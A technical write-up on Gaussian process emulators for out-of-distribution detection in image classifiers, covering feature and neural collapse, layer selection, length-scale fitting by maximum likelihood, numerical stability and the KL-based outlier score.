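A layer that adds its two inputs outputs 5 for both (2, 3) and (100, −95). If the training data lie near (2, 3), then (100, −95) is an outlier, but the next layer receives the same value for it as for a typical input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for this mapping of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs to the same place in feature space.

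If an outlier has the same features as a training image, a GP without noise gives it zero variance and the training image's score. No other detector that uses only those features can find it either.

van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks jointly with a GP on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. One model without protection against collapse classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, yet its AUROC on the house numbers was 49.8%, no better than guessing. Another, which first reduced the features to 25, reached 87.6%. Versions whose training forced the features to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached about 96%. The protected versions also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. The unprotected model does show that high accuracy is no evidence against collapse, which limits what the accuracy condition of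 Chen and colleagues can establish.

Joint training adds another cause of feature collapse, because the GP's objective includes the logarithm of the determinant of K, which decreases as features move closer together. Fitting an emulator to a finished classifier avoids this cause because the features stay fixed. But the classifier's training can still make features overlap, as it did with the dogs and cats.

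### Neural collapse

Feature collapse concerns outliers that land on a known class, while neural collapse is a change in the known classes themselves. Late in training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the features of each class tend to tighten around the class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe four parts of the phenomenon:

- The spread within each class shrinks toward zero.
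- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/9.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- Classification becomes equivalent to picking the nearest class mean.

For C classes, the full arrangement needs at least C − 1 features. The 32 features that Chen and colleagues use are enough for ten classes, but ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768 features, fewer than the 999 needed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

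If collapse were complete, every training image of a class would have the same features, and K would be a matrix of ones, which has no inverse. With a little noise on the diagonal, the variance becomes approximately τ²[1 − k(x, m)²], where m is the class mean, so it depends only on the distance from x to m. K would also be the same for every length-scale, so maximum likelihood could not determine how quickly the variance should rise with that distance.

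Real networks collapse only partially, which can help or hurt detection. It can help because an outlier three units from the class mean is easy to miss if familiar images spread over three units, but obvious if they spread over 0.3. It can hurt because the network tightens a class by discarding information about how its members differ, and an outlier may differ from the class in those same ways.

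Experimental results are also mixed. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both collapse and detection across the layers of VGG17, an image network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers detected outliers better, with a correlation of 0.77. Deeper layers also differ in other ways, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that collapse helps. In a closer comparison, they topped the network with either a trainable block or a fixed one that strengthens collapse. Averaged over eight outlier datasets, FPR95 was 74.0% with the trainable block and 65.1% with the fixed one. With a small vision transformer, however, their full method improved detection even though its features were slightly less collapsed than the baseline's. They also used a score computed from the logits, so the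 results apply only indirectly to a method based on distance.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) did use distances. Adding a training penalty that pulls features toward their class centers lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 93.7% but improved classification accuracy. The drop is small, and the detector included a component trained on real house-number outliers. An emulator built without outliers could not include such a component.

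Even accounts of the same researchers' work conflict. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with observing that features close to neural collapse harm detection, while Harun and colleagues credit Haas's group with showing that inducing collapse improves it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also argues that collapse harms detection, and attributes detectors' failures on simple geometric patterns to the way it compresses features. On this evidence, how tightly a layer's features cluster by class is a poor criterion for choosing the layer, unless they cluster so tightly that the GP has almost no variation left to fit.

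### Earlier layers against the penultimate layer

When a network computes each stage only from the one before, two inputs with identical features at one stage have identical features at every later stage. Later stages therefore cannot recover information about an outlier that an earlier stage discarded. This favors using features from earlier stages, although distances there also reflect lighting, position and texture, which may have little to do with whether an object is foreign to the training data.

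Using a single earlier layer instead of the final one has shown little benefit. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested layers from seven families of vision models and found "at best, marginal and inconsistent improvements" over the final layer. The test put early layers at a disadvantage, because it measured confidence by applying the model's existing final head to features that head was not trained on. A distance-based detector fitted separately to each layer would avoid this problem.

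The best layer also depends on the outliers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the final layer worked best on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Earlier layers worked better on textures and on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures degraded by blur, noise and similar effects. For microscope images of tissue, *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports the strongest results in early layers.

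Adding features from another layer to those of the penultimate layer has worked better than replacing them. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) joined the penultimate features of a vision transformer to those of one earlier layer and computed a single Mahalanobis distance. They used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few images as the in-distribution data and took the outliers from ImageNet-C.

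| Features | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Penultimate layer, normalized length | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| Selected layers, penultimate not required | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Penultimate and one earlier layer | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| The same two layers, with covariance shrinkage | 84.4% | 53.8% |

All rows after the first use normalized features. Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, which makes the estimate more stable when there are many features. Without shrinkage, the second layer added little. A GP on joined layers would have a similar problem because it would have twice as many length-scales to estimate.

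The gain was much smaller for foreign objects. On NINCO, adding the earlier layer and shrinkage lowered FPR95 from 47.3% to 43.2%. With standard ImageNet as the in-distribution data, FPR95 fell from 48.3% to 14.5% on textures but rose from 5.2% to 5.7% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Prototype Fusion*. They compared normalized features with class means at the last three stages of a network and averaged the similarities. This worked better than using the penultimate stage alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the method accepted 5.9% of house-number images, against 19.2% for softmax confidence. It did worse than softmax confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are much more similar to CIFAR-10, accepting 50.3% against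 46.3%.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, used the earlier layers to correct a final-layer score. They trained a small network on in-distribution images to predict each layer's features from the previous layer's, and treated large errors as evidence of an outlier. Adding this correction to the Mahalanobis distance on normalized features lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3 percentage points on average. FPR95 fell in all 76 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in only 27 of 38 on the full ImageNet, where detection of the hardest near outliers improved least.

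None of these experiments used a GP emulator, but they suggest starting with the penultimate layer if the likely outliers are objects similar to the known ones, and adding an earlier layer if damaged images or unusual textures are also a concern. For an emulator, the layer just before the penultimate one is also worth testing, because it gives the GP a nontrivial function to learn and may keep differences between inputs that the penultimate layer loses.

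### Normalizing feature length

The length of an image's feature vector can distort distances. Suppose the feature vectors of cats lie along one axis, with lengths from 1 to 20. A cat whose feature vector has length 20 and points 5° off the axis is 1.7 units from the nearest point on it. An outlier at (0.5, 0.5) points 45° off the axis but is only 0.7 units from the cat at (1, 0), so by distance it looks more familiar than the first cat. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only the direction, and the distances become 0.09 for the cat and 0.77 for the outlier.

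Müller and Hein found this problem in many ImageNet models, where images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were in-distribution. Across 44 models and five outlier datasets, normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. They also used 17 simple synthetic tests, such as images of a single color, which often produce short features. Three models failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests before normalization and none afterward. Normalization made three models worse. Two of those were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as they would under a normal distribution. FPR95 for one of the two rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

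Normalization rescales each image's features by a different amount. The GP's length-scales cannot do this because they rescale each feature by the same amount for all images. Separate GPs for each class do avoid one difficulty that Müller and Hein describe, that of fitting a single covariance matrix to classes with different spreads.

Normalizing the features creates a new problem for an emulator, because the score depends on the length that normalization removes. If the weights for "cat" are (2, 0) and the constant is zero, images with features (3, 0) and (6, 0) score 6 and 12, but both normalize to (1, 0). A noise-free GP cannot pass through two values at one point. One solution is to add a noise term. Another is to keep the length as an extra feature with its own length-scale. At the penultimate layer, one can also recompute the scores from the normalized features and emulate those.

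The kernel settings also need checking, because normalized vectors are never more than 2 units apart. If all features share the same θ, the kernel value between any two vectors is at least exp(−4/θ). That minimum is 0.02 with θ = 1 but 0.67 with θ = 10. With θ = 10, even an input on the opposite side of the sphere would get a variance well below the prior variance.

### Choosing a layer from in-distribution data alone

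Some automatic rules choose layers without using outliers. Hossain and colleagues measure how evenly a layer's within-class variation is spread over its features and pick the layer where this evenness, divided by the number of features, drops most from the previous layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the combination of layers whose scores on in-distribution images are most concentrated. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, their rule lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but on one of the four outlier datasets it raised FPR95 from 37.4% to 45.6%. Concentration is an imperfect guide because a detector that gave every input the same score would have the most concentrated scores but could not detect outliers.

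For an emulator, the following checks are more direct.

1. Divide the in-distribution data into separate parts for fitting the GPs, comparing layers and setting the threshold. Otherwise the choice of layer can bias the threshold.

2. List a few candidates: the penultimate layer and the ends of the one or two stages before it. In a convolutional network, average each channel over the image, as Gul and colleagues did. If hundreds of features remain, project them onto principal components computed from the fitting data, and treat the number of components as part of the choice.

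3. Compare feature lengths within and between classes. If they vary much more than a normal distribution fitted to the features would produce, add a normalized version of the layer as another candidate.

4. Compare distances within classes with distances between class means. If the images of a class nearly coincide and K is almost impossible to invert, try an earlier layer.

5. Fit the emulator and compare its accuracy with the network's on images kept out of the fit. Drop any candidate that falls clearly short.

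6. Look at the predictive variance for the same held-out images. If it is already close to the prior variance, outliers have almost no room to stand out.

7. If computing time allows, retrain the network without one known class and use that class's images as stand-in outliers. Repeat this with several classes, because the best layer for one may be poor for another. Leaving the class out of the GPs alone is too easy a test, since the network has already learned features that separate it from the rest.

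8. Among the remaining candidates, prefer those that did well across the left-out classes, or the one with the most features if there was no retraining. Fix the choice before running or plotting any real outliers.

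## Fitting one Gaussian process per class

After choosing the layer and the scores, the user has to give each class's GP a prior variance τ² and one length-scale parameter θⱼ per feature. With 32 features and ten classes, there are 330 parameters. Chen and colleagues estimate all of them by maximum likelihood, one class at a time.

### Estimating the settings

The likelihood is the probability density that a GP with given settings assigns to the observed scores. For a class with n training images, its logarithm is

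log L = −(n/2) log τ² − ½ log|K| − zᵀK⁻¹z / (2τ²) + constant

where |K| is the determinant of K. For fixed length-scales, it is highest at the value given earlier, τ² = zᵀK⁻¹z / n. Substituting this back leaves the profile likelihood, which depends only on the length-scales:

ℓ(θ) = c − (n/2) log(zᵀK⁻¹z) − ½ log|K|

No formula gives the best length-scales, so Chen and colleagues search for them with a quasi-Newton method, a standard optimizer that follows the slope of ℓ. The two terms usually have opposite effects on the length-scales. The first term penalizes length-scales that are too long for the data, because zᵀK⁻¹z is large when images that the kernel treats as similar have different scores. The second term favors long length-scales, because the determinant approaches zero as the training points become more correlated.

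The earlier example had training points at 0 and 1 with scores of 10 and 9, and θ was simply set to 1. If r is the correlation between the two points, the profile likelihood is

c − log(181 − 180r) + ½ log(1 − r²)

The likelihood peaks at r = 180/181, which means θ ≈ 180 and τ² = 90.5. At x = 3, where the network's score is 7, the GP now predicts 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, whereas with θ = 1 it predicted 0.1 with a standard deviation of 8. Maximum likelihood gives a much better emulator, but its standard deviation is now small even well outside its data.

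The result also depends heavily on the prior mean of zero. Relative to zero, scores of 10 and 9 are nearly constant, so the likelihood favors a long length-scale. If we subtracted their average, the scores would become 0.5 and −0.5, and the likelihood would favor the shortest length-scale available. The reversal is extreme because there are only two points, but any class whose scores vary little around a high level has the same problem to some degree.

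### Why each class has its own process

Chen and colleagues fit a separate process to each class because their kernel is stationary, meaning that the correlation between two points depends only on the difference between them. The "cat" score may vary slowly among cats and drop steeply between cats and dogs. A single process would have to describe both patterns with one set of length-scales, and Chen and colleagues expect the other classes' data to distort the estimates and worsen the predictions. Separate fits also require far less computation.

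The drawback is that the GP for "cat" is never trained on an image with a low cat score. Its prediction falls toward zero far from the cat images only because the prior mean is zero, and if the length-scales are long, it may still be high for images of dogs. The emulator's classification accuracy, which Chen and colleagues use to choose the layer, therefore depends on the length-scales as well as the features.

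Separate GPs are also more likely to flag ambiguous inputs. Suppose a handwritten digit lies between the 4s and the 9s, and the network classifies it as a 4. The GP for 4 can't use the nearby 9s to reduce its variance, so the detector may flag a digit that a pooled GP with the same settings would accept. The effect is largest for small classes, because each class's GP must fit its own 32 length-scales to few examples.

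### Length-scales that are too short

Suppose each of the 32 features has variance s² within a class and we set every θⱼ to s², which looks like a natural choice. The difference between two independent images of the class has variance 2s² in each feature, so the kernel's exponent is about −2 × 32 = −64. Two typical members of the class then have a correlation of about e⁻⁶⁴, or 10⁻²⁸. If the features are independent and normally distributed, even the nearest of 1,000 training images typically has a correlation of only about e⁻²⁹ with a new image of the class. The Gaussian process therefore gives every new image the full prior variance, whether or not the image belongs to the class.

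Multiplying every θⱼ by 64 raises the typical correlation to e⁻¹, or 0.37. The table below gives approximate predictive variances, assuming 1,000 training images, no noise, and independent normal features. The outlier is twice as far from typical training images as they are from one another.

| θ divided by the within-class variance | Correlation of two typical members | Variance for a new member | Variance for the outlier |
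|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻⁶⁴ | 100% of prior | 100% of prior |
| 8 | e⁻⁸ | 99% | 100% |
| 64 | e⁻¹ | 13% | 97% |
| 512 | e⁻⁰·¹²⁵ | 0.06% | 7% |

The detector goes from nearly useless to effective between the second and third rows. No other GP setting has a comparable effect. Real features are correlated, so the effective number of features is smaller and the best multiple is lower. Chen and colleagues do not report their fitted length-scales, so anyone repeating the method should compute the correlations between training images after the fit.

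Both variances are small in the last row, but the outlier's is about a hundred times the member's, a larger ratio than in the row above. The outlier score compares an input's variance with those of validation images, so a long length-scale alone does not ruin detection. Long length-scales cause other problems, however, and maximum likelihood can produce much longer ones than this table includes.

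### Constant targets and the likelihood cap

If both scores in the two-point example are the same, the best correlation is exactly 1 and the best length-scale is infinite. Kemmler and colleagues illustrate this with constant targets and a single feature. When they increased the length-scale from 0.05 to 0.14 and then 2.7, the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit, fell from 8.38 to 0.08 and then −11.23.

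Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved that this happens for any constant, noise-free data under a broad class of kernels. The estimated length-scale is infinite, and in that limit the predictive variance is zero everywhere. Estimating the prior variance at the same time does not prevent this, nor does choosing the length-scale by leave-one-out cross-validation. Their main theorem covers Matérn kernels, a less smooth family than the squared exponential, and an extension covers the squared exponential for a single feature. Nearly constant data give a finite length-scale under Matérn kernels, but small changes in the data can then change the predictions greatly. A prior distribution that makes very long length-scales improbable guarantees a finite estimate, but the user has to choose that prior.

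GP-Adapter, the related detector by Saito and colleagues, also uses constant targets. It fits a GP to the image features of up to 16 examples per class, trying length-scales from 0.10 to 2.0, and rejects any whose log-likelihood exceeds a cap. Saito and colleagues describe the cap as protection against overfitting when data are scarce. With constant targets it also limits the length-scale. For 16 uncorrelated images the log-likelihood is about −22.7, and it generally rises as the kernel widens, so a cap of −5 stops the search partway. They varied the cap in a version that also uses learned text prompts:

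| Cap on the log-likelihood | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.93% | 33.12% |
| 5 | 93.02% | 33.29% |
| 0 | 93.55% | 29.99% |
| −5 | 93.58% | 30.23% |
| −10 | 93.08% | 33.43% |

The best caps raise AUROC by about 0.6 percentage points and lower FPR95 by about three. A cap of −10 loses most of the improvement in AUROC and all of the improvement in FPR95, presumably because the length-scales become too short. The length-scale probably matters more than this experiment shows, because even without a cap the search could not go beyond 2.0, and the image GP contributes only 15% of the combined prediction. The rest comes from a GP on text features that has no length-scale.

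Kemmler and colleagues set the length-scale with a median-distance rule instead of the likelihood, with mixed results. On their task of recognizing unknown bacteria, the rule gave a length-scale of 0.16, while all their methods reached very good AUROC at about 0.03. The poor setting hurt the GP variance less than the other scores. Their training data pooled 50 strains into one class, so the median probably reflected distances between strains more than distances within them. Separate classes would reduce that problem.

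### Why linear scores also favor long length-scales

A network's scores are an exact linear function of its penultimate-layer features. To see how this affects the likelihood, we can multiply every θⱼ by the same factor t and let t grow. We assume no noise, m features and n training images, with n > m + 1.

1. As t grows, K approaches a matrix of ones. One of its eigenvalues approaches n. Another m eigenvalues, which correspond to linear variation across the features, shrink in proportion to 1/t. The rest correspond to curved variation and shrink at least as fast as 1/t². *Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit* (2019) derives expressions for these eigenvalues and for the determinant.

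2. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the term −½ log|K| rises by at least ½[m + 2(n − m − 1)] log t.

3. A linear score varies only along directions whose eigenvalues shrink like 1/t. The quantity zᵀK⁻¹z therefore grows in proportion to t, which lowers the likelihood by (n/2) log t.

4. The net change is at least ½(n − m − 2) log t.

With 32 features, this is positive for any class with at least 35 images. For a class of 1,000 images, the log-likelihood eventually rises by at least 483 log t, so it has no maximum at any finite length-scale. The two-point example had a finite maximum only because it had so few points. For constant scores, step 3 does not lower the log-likelihood, so it rises even faster.

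At the penultimate layer, the fitted length-scales may therefore depend on the optimizer's upper bound, the noise term or the point at which the computation fails. At an earlier layer, the scores are a nonlinear function of the features, so the likelihood can peak at a shorter length-scale. Even there, the likelihood can be highest at very long length-scales if a score is close to a low-degree polynomial and the class has enough images.

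Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*, describe what such a GP turns into. As the length-scale grows, GP regression with a squared exponential kernel approaches polynomial regression, in its predictive variance as well as its mean. When a noise term hides everything except the linear part, the variance is approximately

σ²(x) ≈ τ² (η/n) (1 + M²)

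where η is the noise variance divided by τ², and M is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the class mean. In the 32-feature example with η = 10⁻⁶, this happens when θ is around ten million times the within-class variance. The detector can still find inputs far from the class, but it no longer responds to gaps inside it. If a class consists of two separate clusters, an outlier halfway between them gets a low variance. The user has also paid for a Gaussian process and received roughly a Mahalanobis distance, which is much cheaper to compute directly.

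At even longer length-scales, the noise hides the linear part too. The variance then approaches τ²η/(n + η) for every input, so it can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### Features that the fit ignores

Maximum likelihood tends to give long length-scales to features that barely affect the score, which creates a blind spot. Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove this for an idealized case. If the training points form a grid and the score does not change along one feature, maximum likelihood makes that feature's length-scale infinite, given the settings for the other features. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination, and it is useful for prediction.

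This can greatly weaken detection. Suppose the fitted θⱼ is a million times the within-class variance of feature j. An image that lies 100 standard deviations from the class in that feature adds only 100²/10⁶ = 0.01 to the exponent, which lowers its correlation with a typical class member by about 1%. If its other features look normal, the GP does not detect it as out-of-distribution.

A different problem arises when a feature does not vary within the class. Suppose one feature responds to wings and is zero for every cat in the training data. Its difference between any two training images is zero, so its length-scale has no effect on K or on the likelihood, and the optimizer leaves the length-scale at its starting value. The airplane differs from the cats in this feature, so whether the detector catches it depends on that arbitrary starting value.

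A simple precaution is to base the starting values and upper bounds on how much each feature varies across all the classes. The wing feature probably varies among birds, even if it's constant among cats. The precaution uses only in-distribution data, so it can't help with a feature that is constant in every class. The user has to choose a scale for such a feature without evidence.

### When the fitted kernel is wrong away from the data

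The likelihood is higher for kernel settings that explain the scores where there are training images. Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that learned kernel settings typically predict best on in-distribution data but can do poorly on out-of-distribution data. They tried three remedies: learning how smooth the function is, replacing the GP with a Student-t process, which allows more extreme function values, and learning a more flexible kernel with a neural network. They found some evidence for the first two. They were concerned with prediction, though, and a detector can tolerate poor predictions far from the data if the variance there is high.

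A more flexible kernel can also overfit. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports that when a neural network and a GP are trained together, maximizing the likelihood can overfit by correlating all the data points too strongly, including those that should not be correlated. The emulator has far less freedom to overfit this way because its features are fixed, but fitting its length-scales can still make the points too strongly correlated.

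Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, object to the squared exponential, or Gaussian, kernel itself. They placed training points on a grid in one corner of a square and computed the variance elsewhere. The variance rose quickly outside the corner with Matérn kernels, but with the squared exponential kernel it stayed practically zero over a neighboring region that contained no data. The squared exponential kernel models the function as so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere, so more data in one place also reduce the variance in other places. For a fixed training set, the variance still returns to τ² far enough from the data, but adding data increases the distance required. Estimating the length-scale does not solve this problem.

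It is uncertain how much this matters for an emulator. The bound by Karvonen and Oates on how fast the variance falls requires the training points to contain a full grid. With 32 features, a grid with just two values per feature has about 4.3 billion points, so the bound gives no useful figure for a class of 1,000 images. The bound is more relevant when a class varies in only a few directions, as it can after neural collapse. Karvonen and Oates also prove that if all training points lie on a plane, the variance at any point off the plane stays above some positive value, however many training points there are. This would help detect an outlier with wings, provided that the length-scale for wings is not too long.

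They recommend a Matérn kernel as the default. With distance d and length-scale ℓ, one version is

k(x, x′) = (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

Under a Matérn kernel, the variance at a point can approach zero only if training points come arbitrarily close to it, which is the behavior a detector needs. The rest of the fitting procedure stays the same. Changing the kernel may noticeably alter the detector's decisions, since *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* found that GP-based decisions can change substantially between kernels a user would consider interchangeable.

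### Numerical noise

K is hard to invert accurately when the training points are highly correlated. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures this difficulty. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers up to about 10¹⁶. In a one-dimensional example by Karvonen and Oates with a squared exponential kernel, eight evenly spaced points were enough to exceed that limit.

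The usual solution is the small noise term η on the diagonal of K, which statisticians call a nugget. According to Karvonen and Oates, the default is 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. With this term, the condition number of K is at most (n + η)/η, or 1.3 billion for 1,300 images and η = 10⁻⁶. That is safe in double precision, but neural-network code often runs in single precision, which keeps only about seven digits, so it is better to convert the features to double precision before fitting.

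*An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* (2016) notes that users can estimate the nugget by maximum likelihood, while others advise keeping it as small as possible so that the GP still passes through the data. A small nugget is more natural for a deterministic classifier, but it should not determine the result. If the variances of validation images change markedly when η rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, the length-scales are probably so long that the noise makes up much of the variance.

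### Computing cost

Fitting takes time proportional to n³, where n is the class size. As Kemmler and colleagues explain, the slowest step is a Cholesky decomposition, which writes K as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose. For each new input, computing the mean takes time proportional to n, and computing the variance takes time proportional to n².

For 1,000 classes with 1,300 images each, about the size of ImageNet, one decomposition takes about n³/3, or 0.7 billion, multiplications, and all the classes together take 0.7 trillion. Computing the slope of the likelihood as well brings this to roughly two trillion each time the optimizer tries new settings. A hundred tries would need about 200 trillion, which would take a few minutes on hardware that performs a trillion multiplications per second. Each K takes up 13.5 megabytes in double precision, so all 1,000 take up 13.5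 gigabytes.

A single GP for all 1.3 million images would need a million times as many multiplications per try, and its K would occupy 13.5 terabytes. Fitting by class therefore makes an exact GP feasible at this scale.

Testing an input takes little computation because the network predicts the class, and only that class's GP has to compute a variance. This takes about 1.7 million multiplications, while a typical image classifier uses over a billion to process the same image.

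### Approximations for large classes

For a class of 50,000 images, storing K alone would take 20 gigabytes, and each decomposition would take about 40 trillion multiplications. A class that large requires an approximation, and some approximations distort the variance far from the data, where the detector relies on it most.

The simplest option is to fit the GP to a random subset. Karvonen and Oates show that, with the settings held fixed, removing training points never lowers the predictive variance, so using a subset cannot reduce an outlier's variance. However, it does raise the variance of class members. In the 32-feature example with θ at 64 times the within-class variance, cutting the training set from 1,000 images to 50 raises the variance of a typical new member from 13% of the prior variance to about 40%. The outlier's variance was already at 97% and has little room to rise, so the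 gap between them narrows.

A local approximation instead chooses a small set of training points for each new input, mostly ones close to it. This usually preserves more of the relevant information, and far from the data the variance returns to τ², as it should. However, some local methods also re-estimate the settings for each neighborhood. If an outlier's nearest training images have almost equal scores, the estimated length-scale may be very long, which would give the outlier a low variance. For detection it's safer to estimate the settings once per class and keep them fixed. Chen and colleagues fitted their GPs with laGP, an R package for local approximation, but they list local GPs among possible future improvements, which suggests that they used the package's ordinary GPs.

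Inducing-point methods summarize a class with a small number of representative points u₁, u₂, …, often far fewer than the training images. The simplest version writes the function as a weighted sum of kernel bumps:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ k(x, uⱼ)

Far from every uⱼ, all the bumps are close to zero, so f(x) is close to zero whatever the weights are. The predictive variance is then close to zero as well, and the most distant outliers look the most certain. Better versions add back the part of the prior variance that the bumps can't represent,

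τ² [1 − k_u(x)ᵀ K_u⁻¹ k_u(x)]

where k_u(x) holds the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K_u those among the inducing points. Far from the data this term equals τ², which restores the behavior of the exact GP.

Before relying on an approximation, a user can test it on an invented feature vector many length-scales from all the training data. The reported variance should be close to τ². If it is close to zero, the approximation is unsuitable for detection, even if it predicts the network's scores well.

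## Turning the prediction into an outlier score

For each new input, the GP of a class returns a mean μ and a variance σ², which the detector has to reduce to one number to compare with a threshold. The table compares several proposed formulas on an example in which the network's scores for a class are usually about 10 and the class's GP has a prior variance τ² of 25. A new member of the class gets a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 0.6, while an outlier gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 20. In the table, a higher value always means that the input is more likely to be OOD.

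| Score | Formula | Class member | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | σ² | 0.6 | 20 |
| Share of prior variance | σ²/τ² | 0.024 | 0.8 |
| Mean, sign reversed | −μ | −9.5 | −1 |
| Mean over standard deviation, sign reversed | −μ/σ | −12.3 | −0.2 |
| Negative log density at a typical score t | ½ log(2πσ²) + (t − μ)²/(2σ²) | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| KL divergence from a validation input with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² | ½ log(σᵢ²/σ²) + [σ² + (μ − μᵢ)²]/(2σᵢ²) − ½ | 0.26 | 98.7 |

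The typical score t is 10, and the validation input in the last row has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.5. All six formulas rank the outlier above the class member, but they can disagree on harder inputs because they weigh the mean and the variance differently.

### Variance as a share of the prior variance

Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, define a "knowledge score" as the fraction of the prior variance that the training data remove:

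G(x) = (τ² − σ²)/τ² = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The share in the table is 1 − G. For a GP, G lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 means the prediction comes almost entirely from the prior. Rescaling the network's scores changes σ² and τ² by the same factor and leaves G unchanged.

Within one class, the raw variance and the share rank inputs identically, so the choice between them doesn't matter if each class has its own threshold. The share is better when one threshold applies to all classes. In the example with training inputs at 0 and 1, τ² was 66 for scores of 10 and 9 but 143 for scores of 10 and −9. The raw variance can therefore differ greatly between two classes even when the inputs are equally far from their training data.

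Butler and colleagues use G to filter the inputs to an anomaly detector, which gives no result for any input whose G is below a cutoff. For the rest, it compares the observed output with the GP's mean and reports an anomaly if they differ by more than, say, three standard deviations. On artificial data with 50 training points, this comparison worked considerably better with the filter than without it. They leave the choice of cutoff to future work.

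An emulator could use the same second step with little extra computation, because the network's actual score for the input is already available. Chen and colleagues do not compare the GP's prediction with this score, and the comparison could not replace the variance. At x = 3 in the two-point example, the network's score is 7 and the GP predicts 0.1 with a standard deviation of 8. The difference is less than one standard deviation, so only the variance reveals the outlier.

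### The KL score

Chen and colleagues reason that two inputs from the same class should get similar predictive distributions. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the first becomes a worse match for the second. The outlier score is the average divergence between the new input's distribution and those of the validation inputs in the class.

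For the class member in the table, the logarithm contributes ½ log(0.5/0.6) = −0.09 and the fraction contributes (0.6 + 0.25)/1 = 0.85. Subtracting ½ leaves 0.26. For the outlier, the logarithm contributes −1.8 and the fraction contributes (20 + 81)/1 = 101, so subtracting ½ leaves 98.7. In that fraction, the squared difference between the means (81) contributes about four times as much as the variance (20).

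Averaging over the validation inputs looks expensive but isn't. Expanding the squares gives

s(x) = ½ [A(σ² + (μ − m)²) − log σ²] + c

where A is the average of 1/σᵢ² over the validation inputs, m is the average of their means weighted by 1/σᵢ², and c is the same for every input to that class. A program can compute these three numbers once and never look at the validation inputs again.

The short form also shows that a single validation image with a tiny variance can dominate A and m. Suppose 199 validation images have a variance of 0.5 and one, nearly a copy of a training image, has a variance of 0.0001. That one image raises A from 2 to 52 and carries 96% of the weight in m, so the detector in effect compares every new input with that image. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the data would help prevent this.

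The score also rises when an input looks more typical than most. An input with a mean of 12 and a variance of 0.5 scores 4.0, although a high class score normally indicates a clear example. A very low variance also raises the score, through the term −log σ². With equal means, an input with a millionth of the validation variance scores 6.4, about the same as one with 17 times the validation variance. The detector could therefore flag an exact copy of a training image.

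The score also depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Chen and colleagues divide the squared difference in means by the variance of the validation input. If we swap the two distributions, we divide it by the outlier's own large variance instead, and the outlier's score falls from 98.7 to 3.4. The class member's score barely changes, from 0.26 to 0.22.

Finally, the score has a ceiling. Far from all training data, the mean is 0 and the variance is 25, so the score in this example stays at 122.5 even if the input moves farther away. If the length-scales are so short that validation inputs also get almost the full prior variance, their scores are near the ceiling too, and an outlier cannot score clearly above them at any distance. Chen and colleagues state a theorem that their detector flags every input beyond a certain distance, but the last step of the proof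 drops a minus sign. With the sign restored, no distance satisfies the condition.

### What the zero prior mean contributes

The predictive mean helps to detect outliers only because the prior mean differs from the training targets. For detectors trained on a single class, Kemmler and colleagues make it a rule that the prior mean should lie below the targets, so that the prediction falls as an input moves away from the data. If the prior mean and the targets were both 1, the prediction would be 1 everywhere.

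Subtracting the class average of 10 from the scores before fitting the GP shows how much of the KL score comes from this. The validation mean becomes 0, and predictions far from the data also return to 0. If the variances stay the same, the class member still scores 0.26, but the outlier, whose mean is now about 0, scores 17.7 instead of 98.7.

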